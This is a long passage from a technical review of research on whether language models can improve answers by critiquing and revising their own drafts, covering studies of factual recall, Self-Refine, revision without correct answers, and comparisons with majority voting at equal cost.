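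The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were trained to think, and the researchers could turn this thinking off. For GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models, "thinking" means a prompt that asks for steps.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
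| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 encodes about 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro about 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 fails to recall 34% of all the facts even though it has encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. With thinking, these figures fall to 12% and 11%. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and may do better.

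Larger models do better mostly because they store more facts. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, encoding failures (facts the model never stored) fall from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures (facts it stored but can't recall) rise from 13% to 32%. In a small model, most wrong drafts are about facts the model never stored, so revision has little to draw on. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have usually stored the fact.

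When a model answers directly without thinking, a quarter to a third of the facts are left for revision to recover. When it thinks before answering, only about a tenth are left, and those are the facts that thinking did not bring out.

### Facts that thinking recovers

In models with trained thinking, turning thinking on recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. The table's figures work out to 64% for GPT-5 and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning recovered less, about 34% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for Gemma 3 27B. When the models had not encoded a fact, trained thinking produced the right answer less than 20% of the time. Thinking therefore seems to recover mostly stored knowledge rather than produce good guesses, especially since the questions don't require a chain of deductions.

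This shows that a model can retrieve a stored fact by generating more text before it answers, which is what supporters of revision hope a critique will do. But the models in this test didn't start from a draft, so the result supports thinking before answering, and supports revision only if writing a draft and critique works at least as well.

The 40–65% recovery rate also doesn't account for facts lost through thinking. Calderon and colleagues mention that some facts counted as known without thinking became unknown with it, but the five profiles don't show these losses. For the Gemma 3 models, prompted thinking made it more likely that at least one of the eight answers would be right, but less likely that nearly all of them would be.

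### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall fails more often for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised recall by about 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. A wrong draft about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that such a model never learned the fact.

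The direction of the question also matters. If an article introduces Oasis and then mentions the Boardwalk, asking where Oasis first played follows the order of the text, while asking who first played at the Boardwalk reverses it. Models often answer the first question but not the second, a weakness known as the reversal curse. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions about encoded facts and 74% of reversed ones.

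When Calderon and colleagues offered four answers to choose from, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The models could recognise answers they couldn't produce, which counts against the conclusion, common among earlier researchers, that models learn such links in only one direction.

This is weaker evidence for revision than it first appears, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer and a wrong draft does not. If the draft is "The Stone Roses", a model could answer the direct question of where that band first played and find that it was somewhere else. That would be a good reason to reject the draft, but it would not lead the model to the right answer, Oasis. To find it, the critique would have to list other bands and check each one. A model could do the same before giving its first answer, and thinking did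 reduce GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

Rewording a question, by contrast, had no significant effect on overall performance when Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational wordings in 104 tests. Rewording may still change the answer to an individual question, but a revision prompt that only repeats the question in other words is unlikely to bring out more facts on average. A useful critique would have to add something, such as context like the article's.

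### A strict rule for knowing and a lenient one for storing

WikiProfile's definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it would if both used the same pass rule. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four questions of another kind. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would be scored as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%, even though it was equally good at both kinds of question.

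Real questions about one fact are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect. GPT-5's results give a better idea of its size. Without thinking, the model recalled about 65% of its encoded facts when all four answers were required, but 83% when only the two direct questions counted. Requiring the reversed answers as well therefore accounts for about half of the 35% shortfall. For someone who only wants to know the bassist's name, the relevant shortfall is 17%.

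The reason for the difference is that one successful completion is good evidence that a fact is somewhere in the model, while reliable knowledge shouldn't depend on how somebody asks. The threshold of 0.5 has little influence on the main findings. When Calderon and colleagues raised it to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and at every threshold they tried, thinking brought out more than 10% of facts that were otherwise unknown.

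"Recall failure" can include both questions that a model answers correctly in three out of eight attempts and questions that it never answers correctly. In the first case, revision could easily correct the answer by chance.

The encoding test may also count some correct guesses as stored facts. The roughly 100 words before the missing name could narrow down the possibilities. They can't reveal many answers outright, since Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14% of facts, but a larger model might guess better from the same clues. All the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, so the 95–98% figures may be much too high for company records, local history or specialist literature.

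### Teaching models invented facts

Only a model's developer can know how often a real fact appeared in its training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. As training went on, they asked the models questions about the facts and had them judge whether statements were right or wrong. The training text contained no questions, and the researchers prompted the models to reason before answering.

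All eight models learned to judge whether a fact was true before they could produce it. For a time they could reliably judge whether Hoibalbali cures the disease, but could hardly ever name the cure when asked. More training usually closed this gap, though not in the smaller Phi-4 model. A model checking its own draft before the gap closed could reject a wrong cure, but would seldom produce the right one.

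Davidson and colleagues think this explains why Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions: the models may have seen those facts often enough for both abilities to catch up. That can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Qwen2 model answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly. The two studies also measured different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be judged, including right ones that a model couldn't produce, while Song and colleagues tested only answers the model had generated. A model could easily have a large gap by the first measure and none by the second, and an intrinsic self-correction experiment is closer to the second.

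The researchers then continued training on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off at a much higher level. A model may therefore retain mainly the ability to recognise a fact that it learned early in training and then stopped seeing. Revision would need to restore its ability to produce the fact, which this experiment didn't test.

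### Judging real statements

To see whether larger models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the topics and years with the most coverage. Where coverage was thinner, they could often judge a figure they couldn't produce. The table gives averages over the three topics at two levels of thinking.

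| Model | Thinking | Produces the right answer | Accepts right statements | Rejects wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | 64% | 86% | 84% |

More thinking did not help the models produce these facts. This doesn't contradict WikiProfile, which compared thinking with no thinking. Prices and scores are also arbitrary numbers, so related memories may offer few clues to them.

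More thinking made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept any statement they saw, right or wrong. If they treated their own drafts the same way, they would change fewer right answers to wrong ones but also correct fewer mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed much less of this bias.

Whether such judgements are useful also depends on how many drafts are right. Davidson and colleagues account for this by subtracting the score of a judge who always gives the same verdict. Suppose GPT-5.4, with low thinking, kept the rates in the table on a set of questions where 90% of its drafts were right. It would judge 0.9 × 82% + 0.1 × 64%, or about 80%, of the drafts correctly. Accepting every draft would be correct 90% of the time.

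Without this correction, the gap can be misleading. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano, judged 39% of statements correctly, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Because it also produced almost no right answers, its uncorrected gap is still about 39 points.

### Facts that change

Davidson and colleagues also trained the models further on new versions of the invented facts, replacing the old answer in every training sentence. The models soon produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to judge the two, they accepted both. The training text never stated that the old answer was no longer true, and real news often leaves this out as well. If a draft names a cure or an office-holder that has since been replaced, the model may well judge it correct, even though it could produce the current answer.

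A weaker form of the same problem appeared in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The researchers asked whether a song had held a particular place in the American singles chart in a given week. The models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that place a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect faded as the gap grew to five weeks. Some wrong drafts are near misses of this kind, like the answer that Obama was born in Chicago, and a model checking its own draft may well fail to reject them.

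## Experiments that compare the first answer with the revised one

The most direct way to test revision is to score a model's drafts and its revised answers on the same questions. Since 2023, researchers have mostly done this with mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. In those tasks, the prompt contains what the model needs to check its draft, so the revised answers can score higher without the model recalling any stored facts. Only a few experiments have used questions that depend mainly on stored knowledge.

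### The gains that Self-Refine reported

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) reported some of the largest early gains from revision. In their method, a model writes a draft, then comments on it and rewrites it using the comments, up to four times. The prompts include examples of useful comments, such as a suggestion to replace a slow loop with a formula. They tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, none of which had been trained to think before answering. The table gives GPT-4's scores.

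| Task | Draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, each version's score is how often judges preferred it to the other. For most other tasks, the score is an automatic measure, such as the share of problems solved. The comments made a large difference on some tasks. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

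Revision hardly improved the mathematics scores of any of the three models. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to notice errors. ChatGPT commented that everything looked good for 94% of the solutions. When an outside source identified the wrong solutions, the gain rose to more than five points. None of the seven tasks tests recall of a stored fact, so the gains are not direct evidence about latent knowledge.

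### Revision without the correct answers

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether reported gains would remain if the model had no outside help. They reran published methods on GSM8K, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models answered the HotpotQA questions without any source text.

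Researchers in the earlier experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues tested revision with and without this stopping signal. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and questions | Draft | One revision | Two revisions | With the stopping signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
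| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Revision raised accuracy in every case with the signal and in none without it. Some of the gains could come from elimination. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that discarded each wrong answer and guessed at random from the rest, up to twice, would correct half of its errors on average, and GPT-3.5 corrected 57%.

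The prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonSenseQA without the signal, because it told the model to find problems with its answer. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this set often look relevant, so a model looking for a different answer can easily find one. But they also tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, including one that told it the answer could be correct or incorrect, and none produced a gain. After one revision, its accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 84% to between 74.5% and 81.5%.

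Huang and colleagues traced another reported gain to a weak first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text from given concepts. It was not clearly told to use all of them when drafting, but was asked to look for missing ones when revising. Madaan and colleagues had reported that revision raised the share of concepts ChatGPT covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues changed the drafting prompt to request every concept, the drafts alone covered 81.8%, and revising them lowered coverage to 75.1%.

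In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models could correct their own answers to general tasks through prompting alone. They concluded that revision works under three conditions:

- reliable outside feedback is available, for instance from running a program
- developers have trained the model to revise, usually on a large set of examples
- checking an answer is much easier than producing it

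A request for politicians born in New York meets the last condition, because a model can check each name on its list separately. The Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24, also meets it, because simple arithmetic can verify the result. Most questions about a single fact don't meet it. According to the survey, the main weakness is the critique, since models usually make good use of reliable feedback when they are given it.

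### Confidence and critique

Yang and colleagues treat keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones as separate skills, which they call confidence and critique. Confidence is one minus the harm rate, and critique is the recovery rate.

Yang and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. One of these, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects and mixes recall with reasoning. For open models, they read the probabilities of the four answer letters directly, so these models wrote out no reasoning before answering. The table shows the MMLU results for four of the models, in per cent.

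| Model | Draft accuracy | Revised accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 47.8 | 47.9 | 98.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 83.8 | 85.0 | 99.2 | 11.6 |
| GLM4-9B-Chat | 63.5 | 64.6 | 83.3 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.4 | 49.6 |

DeepSeek 7B almost never corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. GPT-4 Turbo corrected half of its errors, but its accuracy still fell by two points. Models from the same family tended to behave alike. Across all 11 models, accuracy on MMLU rose for nine, stayed the same for one and fell for GPT-4 Turbo, with an average gain of about 0.6 points.

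GPT-4 Turbo's recovery rate is well above the third expected from blind guessing among the other options, so the model evidently had some knowledge about many of the questions it first got wrong. But the researchers sampled its answers at random, so some of the corrections may come from solving the question again.

Prompts and worked examples that help a model keep its right answers tend to make it worse at correcting wrong ones, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues put four examples of revision in Llama3-8B-Instruct's prompt. The more of them showed a right answer being kept, the more right answers the model kept and the fewer wrong ones it corrected.

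To compare models that start from different levels, they also devised a relative score. It assumes that a revised answer is at least as likely as the average draft to be right when its own draft was right, and at most as likely when its draft was wrong. In terms of initial accuracy *a*, recovery rate *r* and harm rate *h*, that means *r* ≤ *a* ≤ 1 − *h*. Final accuracy then has to lie between *a*² and 2*a* − *a*², and the score is its position in that range:

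relative score = (final accuracy − *a*²) / (2*a* − 2*a*²)

A model that starts at 80% accuracy can end anywhere from 64% to 96%. A score of 0.5 means no change. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.38. But a high score doesn't require much skill at finding errors. A model would reach the maximum of 1 if it kept every right answer and re-solved every other question with its usual accuracy.

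### Revision in 29 open models

Zhang published the widest recent test in September 2026. It covers 29 open models, though not every model answered every set of questions. Besides GSM8K, Zhang used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether stated correlations support a causal claim). None of the three tests recall. The table shows how many models lost or gained accuracy, and by how many percentage points.

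| Questions | Fell | Unchanged | Rose | Median change | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | 0 | 8 | −0.6 | −60.9 | +1.7 |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | 2 | 16 | +0.1 | −12.1 | +25.5 |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | 3 | 14 | +0.1 | −41.2 | +27.6 |

For the typical model, then, revision changed very little. The extreme results are somewhat suspect. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A formatting failure is a likely cause, because Zhang counts missing answers as wrong.

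The largest gain on Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%, may not reflect better reasoning either. The model may just have shifted towards answering "no". Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B all started at exactly 84.77%, as they would if each gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question. Only two of the 26 revised scores were higher than that, by no more than half a point.

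Even an unchanged score can result from the scoring rules. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, with no wrong answers corrected and no right answers lost. The revision prompt asked the model to decide whether to keep or change its draft. The model chose to keep it on 869 questions, and the software kept it by default on another 432.

Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ, giving 11 models the same drafts each time. One prompt was neutral, two encouraged the model to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch, with a milder and a stronger version of each. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with the neutral prompt. Pushing models harder to switch changed more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This agrees with the trade-off that Yang and colleagues found, and suggests that better wording alone would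 not have turned the losses on BoolQ into gains.

Revising only selected answers looks more promising. Zhang trained classifiers to select them using features of the draft, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. Revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers that the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. The classifier needs labelled examples for training, so the model is no longer correcting itself unaided. Zhang also calls these results exploratory, because the surviving records do not show that every classifier was tested on separate data.

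### A starting score of 17.4%

Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on GSM8K. Its first answers were right on 230 of 1,319 problems, or 17.4%. Revision corrected 381 wrong answers (a recovery rate of 35.0%) and made 44 right ones wrong (a harm rate of 19.1%), which raised accuracy to 43.0%.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher score of 81.6% for the same model on these problems before any revision. The score comes from CorrectBench, the paper's comparison of 11 revision methods. Several other models show a similar discrepancy. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K before revision.

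| Model | 29-model study | CorrectBench | Confidence and critique study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 81.6% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.5% | 90.6% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.9% | 91.1% | 95.7% |

The low scores therefore reflect the 29-model study's prompting method much more than the models' ability. Ordinary models probably scored low because they had little room to write out their working. Models with trained thinking, which wrote out their reasoning before being prompted separately for the answer, did far better, with most scoring between 72% and 95%. Zhang gives detailed settings for only one ordinary model, OLMo-3-7B, which had a limit of 256 tokens and received the prompt without the usual chat formatting.

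A separate check of Llama-3.1-8B's answers also indicates that its drafts were not its best answers. The model changed its draft on 731 problems, and 381 of those changes turned a wrong answer into a right one. About half of its new answers were therefore right, compared with 17% of its drafts, so the experiment does not meet the survey's requirement that the draft be the best the model can produce. Even after revision, the model's accuracy was 43.0%, only about half of what it achieves in CorrectBench without revision.

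With a better first prompt, the same revision might well lower accuracy. At a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 19.1%, revision breaks even when about 65% of first answers are correct. If both rates stayed the same, a model that started at 81.6% would lose about nine points.

The thinking model Phi-4-reasoning-plus also reached its limit of 1,024 tokens on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts, so a second pass gave it more tokens as well as a draft to review. Revision corrected 27 of its answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. The DeepSeek-R1 models in the study, which are also trained to think before answering, all gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points. If they had a similar limit, some of that gain may come from the extra tokens.

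A weak baseline may also explain the largest gains in CorrectBench, which were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Self-Refine raised average accuracy there from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, yet GPT-4o scored 22.5% before revision and Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.5%. On GSM8K, where the baselines look normal, Self-Refine raised average accuracy by 5.3 points, while asking the models to reason step by step without revising raised it by 5.5.

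### Puzzles that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues found much stronger evidence for revision when they tested five newer models in June 2026. One of their tasks was satisfiability, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. As with sudoku, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

All five models improved significantly on these puzzles. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%. The models hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one. The table compares their rates with those on the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

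| Model | Puzzles: recovery rate | Puzzles: harm rate | Exam: recovery rate | Exam: harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro stands for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the puzzles and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam.)

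Revision rarely made right answers wrong on the puzzles, because models that can check their solutions can avoid changing correct ones. On the exam questions, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still rose because most of the drafts were wrong to begin with.

Results on other reasoning tasks fell in between. On BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, all five models gained between 1 and 12 points when they had to write an answer. When they chose from options, two gained significantly, one gained slightly and two lost slightly. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each type of BBEH problem for how much reasoning it needs and how easily a solver can check the answer. Gains correlated with both ease of checking (0.65) and the amount of reasoning needed (0.54). Types rated low on both, such as recommending films, showed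 no gain or a loss.

In word games, revision usually helped a little. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score fell in Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues. The model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, whether or not the clue was good.

### Recovered knowledge or reshuffled guesses

The exam results look like the best sign in the study that revision can bring out expert knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0% on 200 questions. In numbers of questions, the change looks like this:

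| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Draft right | 10 | 17 |
| Draft wrong | 30 | 143 |

In revision, the model corrected 30 wrong answers but changed 17 of its 27 correct answers to wrong ones. It should have kept most of the 27 if it firmly knew them, so many were probably guesses. Many of the 30 corrections may have been guesses too.

How the exam's makers chose their questions adds to the doubt. They tried candidate questions on leading models and kept mainly those that the models got wrong. Such a set will contain many questions with a wrong option that models tend to choose, and a model that chooses those options can score below chance. Random guessing on five-option questions would be right 20% of the time, which is exactly DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy after revision. Revising may only have moved the model's answers away from those wrong options and closer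 to a random choice.

The revised answers were not purely random, though, since they were right for 37% of the questions where the draft was right and for 17% of the others. This difference could come from some knowledge of the answers, or from the model sometimes repeating its draft.

The gain is also small relative to the number of changed results. If each of the 47 questions whose result changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, there would be 30 or more improvements about 4% of the time. Stav and colleagues count the gain as significant at the usual 5% level, but a two-sided test, which also counts equally large losses, would give about 8%. Some of the repairs may come from the model solving the question afresh, so it would help to know how often it answers each question correctly when asked several times without a draft.

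Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more convincing case of partial knowledge, since its initial accuracy was 34.2% and it kept nearly three-quarters of its right answers after revision. Its accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, to 35.4%.

### Questions that depend on stored facts

The HotpotQA experiment by Huang and colleagues is one of the few that required models to recall facts without source text. GPT-4 answered 49 of 100 questions correctly before revision, 49 after one round and 43 after two. With the stopping signal, it answered 59 correctly, so revision corrected ten answers that were wrong at first. Lucky guesses are less likely here than on multiple-choice questions.

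Those ten answers might be recalled facts, but there are two simpler explanations. The scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so some corrections may have changed only the wording. GPT-4 also sampled its answers at random, so it might have produced some of the ten just by answering again. In any case, the model could not tell which of its answers to keep. Huang and colleagues considered the set of 100 questions too small for a closer analysis of which answers changed.

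CorrectBench also includes HotpotQA, but its results there aren't evidence about recall. GPT-3.5 scores 82.9% before revision, compared with 26% in the experiment without source text, so the models must have had much more information or the scoring must have been far more lenient. On CorrectBench's version, Self-Refine gained 4.7 points on average, while RCI Prompting lost 1.1. Tie and colleagues also report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a method based on questions that check the answer, corrected 52.1% of wrong HotpotQA answers and made 6.7% of right ones wrong. However, those answers came from other models, so Claude may have corrected many of them because it already knew the answer.

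*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (Zhan, Cui and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger and fairer test. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered multiple-choice questions from medical exams, then reviewed their own answers up to ten times, stopping once the model approved its answer. The first prompt already included an instruction to reason step by step, so the drafts were not artificially weak. The last column of the table shows the approximate change in the number of right answers.

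| Questions | Model | Draft | Revised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA (244, Spanish specialist exams) | GPT-4o | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o mini | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
| MedQA (1,273, US licensing exams) | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 88.8% | +13 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o mini | 74.8% | 76.0% | +15 |
| PubMedQA (500, research abstracts) | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o mini | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 |

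The gains are on MedQA, where questions typically describe a patient and require weighing several possible diagnoses, so they may come from better reasoning rather than better recall. Both models lost accuracy on PubMedQA, which depends on interpreting research findings. GPT-4o judged more than 85% of its drafts in each set satisfactory and left them unchanged. This limits the harm revision can do, but it also means the model didn't try to correct many of its errors, including at least half of its wrong drafts on PubMedQA.

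Revision may work better on common misconceptions, because a model that repeats a popular myth may also have stored the correct account. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) tested six models on a subset of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to provoke such errors. The models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered the questions both in its own words and by choosing from a list, and revised its answers up to five times.

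When the models wrote their own answers, they corrected many misconceptions in the first one or two rounds. In later rounds they increasingly replaced true answers with false ones, and accuracy levelled off or fell. When they chose from a list, they rarely changed their answers, right or wrong. But on CommonSenseQA, a prompt to find problems led GPT-3.5 to abandon many right choices.

The early corrections in the models' own words plausibly drew on stored knowledge that the first answer left out. But Rahmani and colleagues deliberately kept their prompts simple, and the direct prompt did not warn the models about misconceptions. With such a warning, the direct prompt might have produced the same true answers without a draft.

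## Experiments that control for extra computation and for starting again

A revised answer can be better than the draft even if neither the draft nor the critique helped. By the time a model finishes revising, it has written much more text than the draft alone, and writing more text often raises accuracy by itself. The model has also had another attempt at the question. Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism takes seven calls to the model: one draft, three critiques and three rewrites. A user could instead use seven calls to generate seven separate answers.

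Two kinds of experiment separate these explanations. One gives revision and a simpler method the same amount of computation and compares their accuracy. The other removes the draft or replaces it with a meaningless one, then checks whether the second answer gets worse.

### Voting as the method to beat

The usual baseline for comparisons at equal computation is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and keeps the most common one. It involves no critique, and the model generates each answer without the earlier ones in its context.

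Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. If a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of five samples will be right 68% of the time, and larger samples will do better. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five will be right 32% of the time, and larger samples will do worse. On an open question, the right answer wins a large vote if it is more common than any single wrong one. With the invented probabilities for the Boardwalk question, "Oasis" would win with 45% of the samples, although greedy decoding gets the question wrong. But voting cannot recover facts that a model almost never samples, so "BMW" would wrongly win the vote on who makes the Volvo B58.

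Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, used this baseline to re-examine several popular methods. They allowed each method about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. They tested mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without trained thinking, on 100 questions from each of five sets. In one method, Reflexion, a model answers and then judges whether it was right. If it decides it was wrong, it writes an explanation of what went wrong and tries again. Voting beat Reflexion on four of the five sets and roughly matched it on HotpotQA.

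Reflexion depends heavily on the model's judgement of its own answers. It beat voting by a wide margin when Wang and colleagues used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop. The stopping signal had a similar effect in Huang and colleagues' experiments. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, Reflexion did only slightly better than with a random judge.

Their measurements of how well GPT-4 judges answers help explain why. When asked for a one-word verdict on HotpotQA answers, GPT-4 accepted 99.4% of the right ones but rejected only 2.9% of the wrong ones. If a model retries only after rejecting an answer, a first round of revision based on those verdicts could correct at most 2.9% of its errors. GPT-4 rejected 6% of wrong answers on CommonSenseQA and 46.1% on harder mathematics problems. Of the five sets, HotpotQA comes closest to testing factual knowledge, but it isn't clear whether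 the models were given the source passages.

### Revision and voting at equal cost

That study used only 100 questions per set and gave no error margins, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. It tested Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. These models were not trained to think before answering, but the prompts asked them to reason step by step.

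The study covers seven methods: a single answer, a single answer with a plan, Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion, a debate between copies of the model, and the best of eight samples as chosen by the model. One version of Reflexion follows the published description. The other, forced Reflexion, skips the model's judgement and always reflects and retries three times. At 7B, Mirzaei ran only four of the seven methods, leaving out planning, debate and the published version of Reflexion.

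Mirzaei counted every token that a method generated, including critiques and reflections, and compared the method with voting that used the same average number of tokens. On GSM8K, for example, Self-Refine with the 7B model used 1,374 tokens per question, enough for nearly five samples of about 285 tokens each. Mirzaei drew 16 samples per question, measured the accuracy of voting with different numbers of them, and interpolated to estimate that voting would score 92.3% at 1,374 tokens. Self-Refine scored 88.7%.

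The table gives the accuracy of both revision methods and of voting at each method's cost, in per cent.

| Model and questions | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at that cost | Forced Reflexion | Voting at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
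| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

Both revision methods scored below voting every time. At 7B they trailed it by 3.6 to 10.1 points, and all four differences were statistically significant.

Self-Refine also did no better than answering once. Its accuracy was the same in five of the six rows and lower in the other. The model may have kept nearly all its answers, or its corrections and new errors may have cancelled out. Either way, revision produced no gain in these experiments, so there is none for extra computation to explain. Self-Refine did worse than voting because using the extra tokens for voting raised accuracy.

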